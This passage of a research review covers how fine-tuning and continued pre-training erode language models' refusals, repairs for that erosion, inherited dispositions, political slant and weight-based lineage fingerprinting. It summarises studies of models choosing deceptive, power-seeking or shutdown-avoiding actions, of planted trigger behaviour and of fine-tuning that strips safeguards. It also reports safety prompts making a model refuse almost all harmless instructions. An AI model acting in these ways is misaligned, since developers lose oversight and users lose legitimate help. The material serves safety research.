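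Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. The rate measured by the grader rose from 19.2 to 40.3 percent in Korean, but only two of four readers found a rise. The team tested one grader on small models, so the amount of exaggeration may differ with other graders or larger models.

The other studies checked their graders less thoroughly. Jiang and colleagues chose GPT-5 as their grader because it agreed most closely with human labels, and Nakao and Takemoto checked 45 responses by hand. Neither check shows whether a grader makes different errors on a model's responses than on its descendant's.

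Refusal rates are easier to judge than harm, but they measure something different. Tiny Aya's refusal rate in English fell by 5.3 points without a detectable rise in flagged answers. SafeTune's clinical model sometimes neither refused nor answered, and it replied to one harmful request by repeating a stock sentence about regulations.

### Why refusals wear away

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting. In their account, a model learns safety as its first task and the new field as its second, and ordinary training on the second does nothing to preserve what the model learned in the first. They found that several methods designed to prevent forgetting also made harmful requests less likely to succeed, which supports this view.

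Safety can disappear much faster than knowledge, which forgetting alone does not explain. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, then law, then code. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8.

Another explanation is that new tasks and refusals depend on some of the same features. Guo and colleagues looked for the directions in the adapter weights that mattered most for safe answers. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90 percent of the variation in their measure. When they identified these directions but did not protect them, the safety score was 44.2. Blocking changes along them raised it to 79.6, which is good evidence that the overlap contributes to the loss of safe behaviour.

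Results from Tiny Aya also suggest that the direction of weight changes matters. Random changes as large as those from fine-tuning produced no detectable rise in flagged Korean answers. Chhabra and colleagues compared Llama 2 with a medical version and found that harmful and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart in the medical version's internal activity.

It is less clear whether safety occupies a separate set of directions that developers can protect without limiting learning. Seth and colleagues cite work by Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that changes for safety and for capability could not be cleanly separated. In SafeAnchor, blocking all changes along the safety directions lowered the average score in the new fields from 62.7 to 58.3, so some useful learning appears to depend on those directions.

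A further explanation is that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. Guo and colleagues attribute this finding to Qi and colleagues. Once a reply has begun with a refusal, the rest usually follows from it. If $z$ is the difference between the model's scores for a refusing and an answering start, and these are the only two options, the probability of refusal is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

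If training moves $z$ from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability falls from 62 to 38 percent. Many tests always select the model's most likely token, so the model would switch from always refusing that request to never refusing it. This could explain how a modest change in the weights leads to a large change in a measured refusal rate.

The content of the training examples must affect refusals too, not just the first words of the answers. If only the first words mattered, any training on helpful answers should weaken refusals, but SafeTune's mathematics data also consisted of helpful answers and lowered refusals by at most 5.6 points.

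These explanations are compatible, but the experiments behind them used fine-tuning. Continued pre-training could also weaken refusals by pulling the model back towards continuing documents instead of answering as an assistant.

### Mixing safety examples into the training data

The simplest repair is to add examples of refusals to the new data, which extends replay to safety. Guo and colleagues compared this method with others while training Llama 2 on five fields in turn. Their safety score averages the refusal rate on HarmBench, a truthfulness score and a score for avoiding bias. SafeGrad, one of the other methods, removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety training.

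| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Safety examples slowed the decline but did not stop it. They also lowered the average score on the new tasks, from 62.7 to 60.9 after the first three fields.

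Mixing in refusals worked better on Tiny Aya, perhaps because the training was shorter. Nikkumbh and colleagues added 47 of the model's own refusals to the training data, with five copies of each. In two runs, the grader flagged 6.2 percent of Korean answers, compared with 15.5 and 18.9 percent without the refusals. However, the model then refused about 15 percent of harmless English requests, up from 9.6 percent for the original model. The refusals also came from the same benchmark as the test requests, although the team kept the individual prompts separate.

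The method is practical for outsiders because they can collect refusals from the parent before training, without needing the original developer's safety data.

### Constraining what training can change

SafeAnchor, the most effective method in the table, works in three steps:

1. Use 500 examples of safe behaviour to find the directions in the adapter weights that matter most for it.
2. During training on the new field, remove most of each update along those directions.
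3. After each field, test the model on 200 harmful requests, and give it a short round of safety training if refusals have fallen by more than 5 percent.

In its strict form, the second step replaces an update $g$ with

$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g$$

where the columns of $V$ are the protected directions, each of unit length and at right angles to the others. If the update is (3, 4) and the first coordinate is protected, the model receives (0, 4). The full method allows some change along protected directions in layers that matter less for safety.

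The method lowered performance on the new tasks by 1.3 points after training on three fields, and it made each training step about 18 percent slower. On Mistral 7B, the final safety score was 82.6, compared with 39.2 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Llama 2's starting average of 91.4 looks high, because it requires a truthfulness score of at least 74 even if the model scored perfectly on the other two parts. The newer Llama 3.1 8B scored about 52 on the same truthfulness test in the Estonian project. Different scoring rules may explain the gap, but independent replication would make the results more convincing. The experiments also used only adapters on 7-billion-parameter models, so the method may not work for runs that change all the weights.

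Alssum and colleagues tested more general methods from continual learning, the study of how models learn successive tasks without forgetting. Some penalise changes to weights that matter for safety, while others replay safety examples or merge models after training. The best method was Dark Experience Replay, which stores harmful prompts together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. Training then minimises

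$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\big\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $f_\theta(x)$ are the current model's scores on a stored prompt $x$, and $z$ are the stored scores. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training preserves the old behaviour. Stored scores carry more information than the text of a refusal, because they also record how likely the safe model considered the alternatives.

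This method gave the best balance of safety and usefulness across three tasks and three model families, including when the new data contained harmful examples. It requires extra computation and a set of safety prompts. Alssum and colleagues had suitable data because they had done the safety training themselves.

### Restoring refusals afterwards

Developers can also repair a finished model by changing its weights directly. For SafeTune's clinical assistant, the best method was SafeMerge, which mixes weights from a safer model into selected layers. In about four seconds, it raised the HarmBench refusal rate from 57.5 to 72.0 percent, still well below the original 87.0 percent. Medical accuracy also rose, from 50.6 to 53.1 percent.

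Such repairs need careful calibration. A different method, applied at full strength, lowered the refusal rate to 13.5 percent and medical accuracy to 20.7 percent. Another repair raised refusals in a mathematics model but cut its score on a maths test to zero.

A higher refusal rate is not always better. When Seth and colleagues repeated the legal fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B with constrained updates, the average refusal rate was 93.6 percent, up from 80.3 percent before any fine-tuning. Without a separate test on harmless requests, it is unclear whether the model had become safer or just more likely to refuse any request.

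Chhabra and colleagues did include such a test. Their method, SPECTRA, uses information from the parent model to strengthen a finished descendant's refusals without further training. The table shows the share of harmful requests in each model's field that succeeded before and after SPECTRA was applied, and the change in refusals of 1,000 harmless requests.

| Model | Before | After | Change in false refusals |
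|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 points |

The repair helped least on the Llama 2 finance model, which already complied with few of these requests. The Gemma 2 finance model improved most, but its score on one reading-comprehension test fell from 91.0 to 86.0. The method also needs separate settings for each model.

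A reminder to behave responsibly is easy to add to a prompt, but Nakao and Takemoto found that it lowered the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. It also made the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma refuse 96.3 percent of harmless instructions, up from 7.0 percent.

SafeMerge had a similar but smaller side effect in Chhabra and colleagues' comparison, raising false refusals by 11 to 19 points. The results for SafeTune's clinical assistant do not include refusals of harmless requests, so some of its apparent recovery may come from refusing to answer patients' legitimate questions.

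## What descendants inherit from the original pre-training

Knowing a descendant's parent helps in judging its safety only if the relevant traits survive further training. Refusals often don't survive, but other traits may be more durable. Even Chen and colleagues, who expect a parent to matter less with each generation, acknowledge that some properties from pre-training may resist later change. The best evidence of this concerns knowledge that a model never acquired.

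### Knowledge the parent never had

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether leaving dangerous subjects out of pre-training makes a model hard to misuse after release. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model used the full corpus. For the others, they filtered out text related to biological threats, flagging any document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, or 8.4 percent of the main corpus. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens.

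The team tested for the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities showed no clear loss.

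O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on scientific text about the removed subjects for two passes, 305 million tokens in all. Two runs updated all the weights, and two updated only adapters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best existing post-training defences.

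One of those defences was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the same training left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged. Circuit breaking probably failed because it blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights, so small changes can restore that access. A filtered model has to learn the subject from the new text.

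Filtering limits only the knowledge stored in a model's weights. When the team put a relevant research abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when a document was also supplied. Filtering the parent's training data may therefore give little protection once a descendant is connected to a search engine.

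### 300 million tokens and 200 billion

Thomson's continued pre-training run used 200 billion tokens, about 650 times as many as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, but token counts are a poor guide to whether an ordinary run could overwhelm the protection.

The attack's 305 million tokens were all about the missing subject, whereas a legal and tax corpus contains very little biology. Whether the gap survives depends on the amount of relevant text. A run of 200 billion tokens would match the attack if 0.15 percent of its corpus were relevant. For the 25 billion tokens of German medical text used to train DeFineMed's Mistral 7B, the share would be 1.2 percent. A gap in biological knowledge is therefore more likely to survive training on case law than on biomedical papers.

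Replay could also close the gap by accident. If a developer trained a filtered parent on about 67 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, the size of Thomson's replay share, less than half a percent of those tokens would have to be relevant to match the amount used in the attack.

The difference also looks much smaller when measured in training steps. Thomson's batches were more than 100 times larger than the attack's, so one pass through its corpus takes only about five times as many steps as the attack. Model size matters too, because a much larger parent that performs well on general biology might learn the missing material faster than a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

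O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the cost of collecting good text is the greater obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

### Dispositions installed late in training

Filtering seems to work less well against unwanted behaviour than against unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and the models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that models learn scientific facts from a small set of documents, while a willingness to help with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text.

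Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied where such dispositions come from. They generated millions of documents, including news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. In one set the AI acts as its developers intend, and in the other it deceives them, seeks power or avoids being shut down. The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that met this text at different times:

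- throughout training, as about 1 percent of the 550 billion tokens
- only during mid-training, the last 50 billion tokens
- only in an extra billion tokens of continued pre-training, half synthetic and half replay.

The first method used about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, and each of the others used about 500 million. The test described a scenario and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned one. The last column covers the same scenarios as the first, but after the models had undergone supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

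| Synthetic text | Base model, scenarios in the text | Base model, other scenarios | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| Aligned AI, mid-training | 6.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% |
| Aligned AI, last billion tokens | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned AI, mid-training | 67.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% |
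| Misaligned AI, last billion tokens | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% |

Random choices would give 50 percent, so the model without synthetic text had only a weak preference. The large shifts from its rate are more informative than the rate itself, which doesn't mean that ordinary models misbehave nearly half the time.

In the base models, the training applied last had the largest effect. It took only about 240 steps but produced both the lowest and the highest misalignment rates. Late training can therefore add dispositions as well as remove them, so a developer who starts from a well-behaved parent model may end up with a badly behaved descendant, or the reverse.

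The result is weaker evidence about a typical run on legal or medical text, because half of the final billion tokens described how AI systems behave. The learning rate was also high, at three quarters of the original peak and more than ten times the highest rate in Thomson's merging experiment.

Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. The two models from the final run were 72.6 percentage points apart before post-training and 33.1 afterwards, and both remained on the expected side of the model trained without synthetic text. The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout ended on the opposite side from the one expected, at 26.8 percent, well below the 41.0 percent of the model without synthetic text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they trained each version only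 once.

The dispositions also survived some unrelated training. Misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels after another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. But when the team fine-tuned four of the models on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips or dangerous sports recommendations, all four became broadly misaligned. The model trained on stories of well-behaved AI was not reliably more resistant than the rest.

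Fiction about kind AI companions worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions, perhaps because the documents were closer to the test. Adding the aligned text in the last billion tokens lowered the average score on seven general tests by about 2 points, with MMLU falling from 53 to 47.

### Writing safety judgements into the training text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn unsafe behaviour even from safe text. They demonstrated this with MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. In this world, stating that a drug causes heart failure counts as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects, but telling someone which drug to use to cause heart failure counts as harmful.

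In one experiment, researchers removed the harmful statements from a small model's training text but kept the side effects, from which the model could still infer what had been removed. After fine-tuning on harmless data, 43.2 percent of harmful requests succeeded. Removing the side effects too brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. A parent model trained on filtered text may therefore pass on enough related knowledge for a descendant to reconstruct part of what was removed.

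Li and colleagues propose inserting short safety judgements into the pre-training text. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words and have a small classifier label each one safe or unsafe. An unsafe label comes with a category, such as violence, and a marker that ends the text. The model learns to predict these labels along with the words, so it can later check its own answer and stop if it is unsafe.

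In MedSafetyWorld, this reduced the success rate after harmless fine-tuning to 2.2 percent, and accuracy on safe questions was 75.0 percent. The team also pre-trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The model with safety judgements resisted manipulated prompts and both harmless and harmful fine-tuning better than an ordinary one.

These experiments assume an attacker who can use and fine-tune the model only through the developer's service, but someone who downloads the weights can train on any text, in any amount. Continued pre-training on plain documents might also weaken the habit, because passages in those documents are followed by more text and never by a safety label. A developer who wants to preserve the habit could label the new corpus in the same way.

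### Passing safety to unrelated models

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can Native Safety Travel?* whether other models can acquire this kind of safety without repeating the pre-training. Their teacher model was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages into safer text, refusals and educational articles. The student model, SmolLM2, was the same size but had ordinary pre-training.

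The student writes its own answer to each safety prompt. At every position, training compares its probabilities for the next token with the teacher's and reduces the difference:

$$L = \sum_{l}\sum_{v} p_l(v)\,\ln\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

Here $p_l(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ at position $l$, and $q_l(v)$ is the teacher's. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one starting a refusal and one starting a harmful answer. If the student assigns each a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns the refusal token 0.9, the position adds 0.51 to the loss. This falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Because the student generates the text, training corrects the student's own mistakes.

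Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned the student on school mathematics. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for the same model with ordinary safety post-training. The student also averaged 48.2 percent on general tests, while the teacher averaged 27.4 percent. The method works between models with different tokenizers, and the team used it to improve Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

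Mathematics is a mild test because it weakened refusals less than any other subject in the SafeTune experiments. The result still matters for provenance because it means two models can share a safety trait even if their weights are unrelated.

### Political slant

Descendants can also inherit traits their developers don't want. Thomson's parent, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 51.5 out of 100 for political neutrality in Chen and colleagues' tests. Snowdon, the version they made before continued pre-training, scored 85.3, and the finished Thomson scored 97.3. The smaller parent, Qwen3.6-35B, scored 78.5, and its descendants scored 91.5 and 98.5.

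A parent's country of origin doesn't predict its score well. Among other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 31.3 and Kimi K3 scored 33.5, but GLM-5.2 scored 91.0, higher than the American GPT-5.4 at 83.8. A buyer would learn more from testing the specific parent model.

Chen and colleagues used the Public AI Constitution to define the values they wanted the model to have. This set of principles comes from an open project that invites public contributions and debate. They chose it over AI companies' own constitutions because anyone can inspect and modify it. They first edited the model's weights to suppress the unwanted behaviour, then trained the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

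Some of the pairs came from subject experts, who questioned an early model about politics, history and social issues as well as neutral subjects such as mathematics. When an answer conflicted with the constitution, the experts corrected or rewrote it, and their version became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. Three open models produced more pairs by rewriting other answers with the constitution as a guide. Another model then discarded rewrites that were out of date, evasive or vague, which should discourage the trained model from declining to answer in order to appear neutral.

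The main part of the training loss for each pair has this form:

$$L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{|y^+|}\ln\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\frac{1}{|y^-|}\ln\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The model is $p_0$ before this training and $p_\theta$ during it, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Dividing by the lengths $|y^+|$ and $|y^-|$ keeps long answers from dominating, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference.

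The ease of the change suggests that much of the slant came from Alibaba's post-training rather than the original pre-training. Chen and colleagues worked from that hypothesis. Hartford's *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B*, on a separate project to change Qwen's political answers, similarly claims that Chinese open-weight models have often learned the facts about sensitive events, but that post-training suppresses or reframes them. Neither project's success proves this, because later training could also override a slant that began in pre-training. Comparing Qwen's base and instruction-tuned versions on the same political questions would be a more direct test.

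Continued pre-training probably wasn't the main cause of Thomson's further 12-point gain. The later reinforcement learning also included rewards based on the constitution. Merging with Snowdon may have helped keep the earlier gain, since merging with Alibaba's original instead would have brought back part of the behaviour the team had just removed.

### Who judged neutrality

Snowdon's developers evaluated it on Perspective Bench, a set of prompts on contested geopolitical topics. Five language models grade each answer on six criteria and vote on its overall ideological lean. The results become a score from 0 to 100, and both sizes of Snowdon scored about 75 points higher than their parent models.

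That gain is much larger than the large Snowdon's 34-point improvement in the main neutrality results. The models answered Perspective Bench without an extended reasoning stage, while the large models used one for the main results. The two sets of scores are therefore not interchangeable, and the details of the Perspective Bench panel may not apply to the main scores of 51.5, 85.3 and 97.3.

A panel of five judges can correct individual mistakes. If each judge misclassified one answer in five, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. But language models learn from much of the same text and may share a slant. If all five treat one side's account as neutral, the majority vote will have the same bias. Judges from several countries with different political views, reading answers without knowing which model wrote them, would be a useful check.

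The test is not fully independent of the models either. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial research lab's technical report on Snowdon's method also introduces Perspective Bench, and Chen and colleagues used the benchmark to choose the final Snowdon versions. Picking the best of several candidates on a test tends to inflate the winner's score on it. This inflation is unlikely to explain a gain of 75 points, but it makes small differences between versions less reliable.

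Changing political answers may also have affected safety. In the same experiments, Snowdon's refusal rate for unsafe requests was only 0.8 percentage points lower than its parent's. This small difference gave little indication of the large model's 17-point drop in the later adversarial tests.

### Behaviour planted in a parent

Someone could also deliberately plant unwanted behaviour in a model before releasing it. *Alignment Pretraining* provides some indirect evidence that such behaviour could last, since what its misaligned models learned late in training partly survived post-training.

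These models showed their behaviour openly, but a hidden behaviour might appear only in response to a rare word or phrase. Tice and colleagues tried a harmless form of this by adding stories to the training text about a virtuous character represented by a special token. When they told the model that it was this character, it chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did. The evidence is weak because they had also filtered discussion of AI out of the training text, which reduces misalignment by itself.

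False knowledge proved harder to instill. O'Brien and colleagues added incorrect biology to the last stage of pre-training, hoping to make their filtered models even more resistant to relearning. The models learned the real material slightly more slowly during later attacks, but the false text often raised their scores on the biology questions. The team suspects that the false text taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better, but not a coherent set of false beliefs.

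Continued pre-training may have little effect on behaviour triggered by a rare phrase if the phrase never appears in the new text. Tests of forgetting that use only ordinary prompts would not show whether the behaviour had survived, because the model would respond normally to them before and after the training.

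## Tracing descent from the weights

A buyer worried that a model has inherited a slant or a planted behaviour first has to know which parent it came from, and the developer may not have disclosed this. Anyone who has the weights of the model and a suspected parent can look for a fingerprint, a measurable trait that persists in a model's descendants and is absent from unrelated models.

### Why descendants resemble their parents

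Pre-training starts from random weights, and two separate runs almost certainly start far apart. To see how far, write out the weights of two models in the same order as two long lists, $A$ and $B$, and calculate their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_j A_jB_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j A_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j B_j^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Two lists of $n$ random numbers centred on zero typically give a value of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion weights.

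Further training adds a change to the parent's weights. If the change has no particular relation to those weights and is $r$ times as large overall, the similarity between parent and descendant is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

A change a tenth as large as the parent's weights leaves a similarity of 0.995, and even a change as large as the weights themselves leaves 0.71. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights far less. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) measured a similarity of 0.9998 between Llama 2 7B and a fine-tuned descendant, Nous-Hermes, which implies a change of about 2 percent.

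Normalisation weights, which rescale the signals passing between layers, usually all start at 1 rather than at random values. They can therefore look alike in unrelated models.

### The spread of the attention matrices

Comparing weights one by one requires two models of the same shape. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, avoid this by reducing each layer to four numbers. Their method uses the attention matrices, which control how a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one:

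1. In each layer, take the four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread.
3. For each type of matrix, list the standard deviations from the first layer to the last and rescale the list to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
4. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its list by interpolation.
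5. Calculate the correlation between the two models' lists.

Suppose a parent with four layers has spreads of 2, 4, 3 and 5, and a descendant has 2.1, 4.0, 3.2 and 5.1. Subtracting the averages, 3.5 and 3.6, leaves (−1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, 0.4, −0.4, 1.5). The correlation is the sum of the products, divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

$$\frac{4.9}{\sqrt{5\times 4.82}}\approx 0.998$$

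An unrelated model with spreads of 3, 2, 5 and 4 has the same four values as the parent, but in a different order. The correlation depends only on the pattern across layers, so the products cancel and the correlation is 0.

The calculation needs the weights but no test questions, and it takes very little computing power. Yoon and colleagues checked documented cases, such as NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, and found that the curves of parent and descendant were almost identical. However, unrelated models also correlate, unlike in the toy case, where the correlation was 0. Most of the correlations among the twelve models in the study were between 0.3 and 0.7, probably because the spread changes with depth in a broadly similar way in many models. Within Alibaba's Qwen family, they ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore much weaker evidence of descent than it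 appears.

*SELF* (2025) summarises the weights by their singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Descendants of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B were less than 21 units from their parents on its distance scale, while unrelated models were more than 34 units away. The gap remained after large-scale continued training on text from other fields, but the test included only ten unrelated models.

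### Comparing activations

Two models can also be compared by the activations they produce, the numbers that pass through their layers as they process text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, gave two models the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA and recorded the activations in one layer of each. For each model, they built a table of how similar the activations were for every pair of samples. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, after centring, their similarity is

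$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables that record how similarly each model represents every pair of inputs. If two models both represent questions about law and tax in similar ways and questions about cooking very differently, their tables will agree, even if the individual activations look nothing alike. Each table has 200 rows and 200 columns whatever the size of the model, so the method also works on a descendant with fewer or narrower layers.

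Llama 2 7B had an average similarity of 0.96 with its descendants and 0.24 with unrelated models. It also had low similarity to OpenLLaMA and Amber, which share the Llama architecture but were trained from scratch on other data. The gap between descendants and unrelated models depended on the choice of samples. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups.

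REEF can identify a model's likely family more reliably than its specific parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran REEF on 34 models and included other members of each suspect's family among the candidates. The correct parent ranked first for 15 of 22 suspects and in the top three for 21.

Activations may also reflect what a model learned from other models' outputs. FuseLLM combines the output distributions of Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its REEF similarity was almost 1 with Llama 2, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT. Scores like the last two would be hard to interpret without knowing how the developer trained the model.

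Other methods use more specific activations. *AttnDiff* (2026) measures how a model's attention shifts when a text contains a contradiction, and finds that the shifts cluster by lineage. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses activations related to refusals. These activations were almost uncorrelated between independently trained models of about 7 billion parameters. All these methods need enough computing power to run both models.

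### Traces of the random starting point

A language model predicts some tokens more often than others even before it is trained on any text. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained models random sequences of tokens and recorded which token each model predicted next. One model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for about 10 percent of the sequences, although its vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. The most frequently predicted token changed when the same architecture started from different random weights.

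These preferences leave a weak trace in the trained model. Li and colleagues' method for detecting it, SeedPrint, works like this:

1. Feed the same random inputs to both models, so that the meaning of the text plays no part.
2. In the last hidden layer of each model, find the positions with the highest average activation.
3. Keep the positions that are on both models' lists.
4. For each of these, measure whether the two models' activations rise and fall together across the inputs.
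5. Test whether these correlations are higher than those from two tables of random numbers.

The result is a p-value, the probability of correlations at least this high if the models were unrelated. Li and colleagues count anything below 0.01 as a match. They trained four small models on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Each trained model matched its own starting weights, with p-values below 0.003, and none matched the starting weights of any other model it was tested against.

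The p-values are approximate because the baseline consists of random numbers rather than real unrelated models, though Li and colleagues found that correlations between independently initialised models followed a distribution similar to the baseline's.

### Testing whether two models are independent

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test, with exact p-values, of whether two models began from independent random weights. Two models can count as independent even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs, so the test is designed to detect descent by weights but not distillation.

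The test works because the numbering of a layer's hidden units is arbitrary. Before training, unit 1 is no more likely than unit 500 to have any particular weights, and the usual training algorithms treat all units alike. Shuffling the units of one model therefore produces another model that was equally likely to arise. A descendant keeps its parent's numbering, so its unit 1 should resemble the parent's unit 1 more than the parent's other units. If the two models are independent, their units should match no better in the original order than in a shuffled one.

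The simplest version compares the original similarity with that of $T$ shuffled copies:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled copies at least as similar}}{T+1}$$

With 99 shuffled copies, $p$ cannot be smaller than 0.01. To get smaller values without millions of shuffles, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. They then test whether the pairing follows the original order. With ten units, a random pairing would match the original order about once in 3.6 million attempts, and real layers have thousands of units. The final p-value combines the results from all the layers.

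The team tested 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, and the method identified all 69 pairs that were related. P-values for descendants of Llama 2 7B were too small for the computer to represent, below about $10^{-307}$. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

To check for false positives, the team trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. None of the p-values was below 0.02. Sharing an architecture and data was therefore not enough to make the independently trained models look related.

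The exact test applies only to models with the same architecture and ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues developed a more general version that compares two sets of activations and can match individual layers. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Its output is not guaranteed to be a valid p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 independent pairs.

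A small p-value does not show which model came first, or whether the two are siblings rather than parent and descendant. Release dates, intermediate checkpoints or comparisons with other models in the family can help determine the direction of descent.

### What survives more training

Li and colleagues compared several methods on descendants of Llama 2 7B. In the table, higher similarity scores and lower p-values are stronger evidence of descent. "Direct cosine" is the cosine similarity of the weights, and "attention spread" is the correlation used by Yoon and colleagues.

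| Descendant | Further training (tokens) | Direct cosine | Attention spread | REEF | SeedPrint p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.995 | $1\times10^{-41}$ |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | $1\times10^{-96}$ |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | $4\times10^{-100}$ |
| Meditron | 48 billion | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.0005 |
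| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.686 | 0.948 | 0.995 | 0.002 |

The first three models were fine-tuned, so the evidence on continued pre-training comes from Meditron and Code Llama. The traces had clearly begun to fade in Code Llama, except for the REEF score, which hardly changed.

Li and colleagues count Code Llama's direct cosine of 0.686 as a missed detection. By the earlier formula, this value corresponds to a change about as large as the parent's own weights. But it is still far above what unrelated models of this size may produce. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a sample of Mistral 7B's main weight matrices with those of an unrelated model of the same shape and found a similarity of 0.003.

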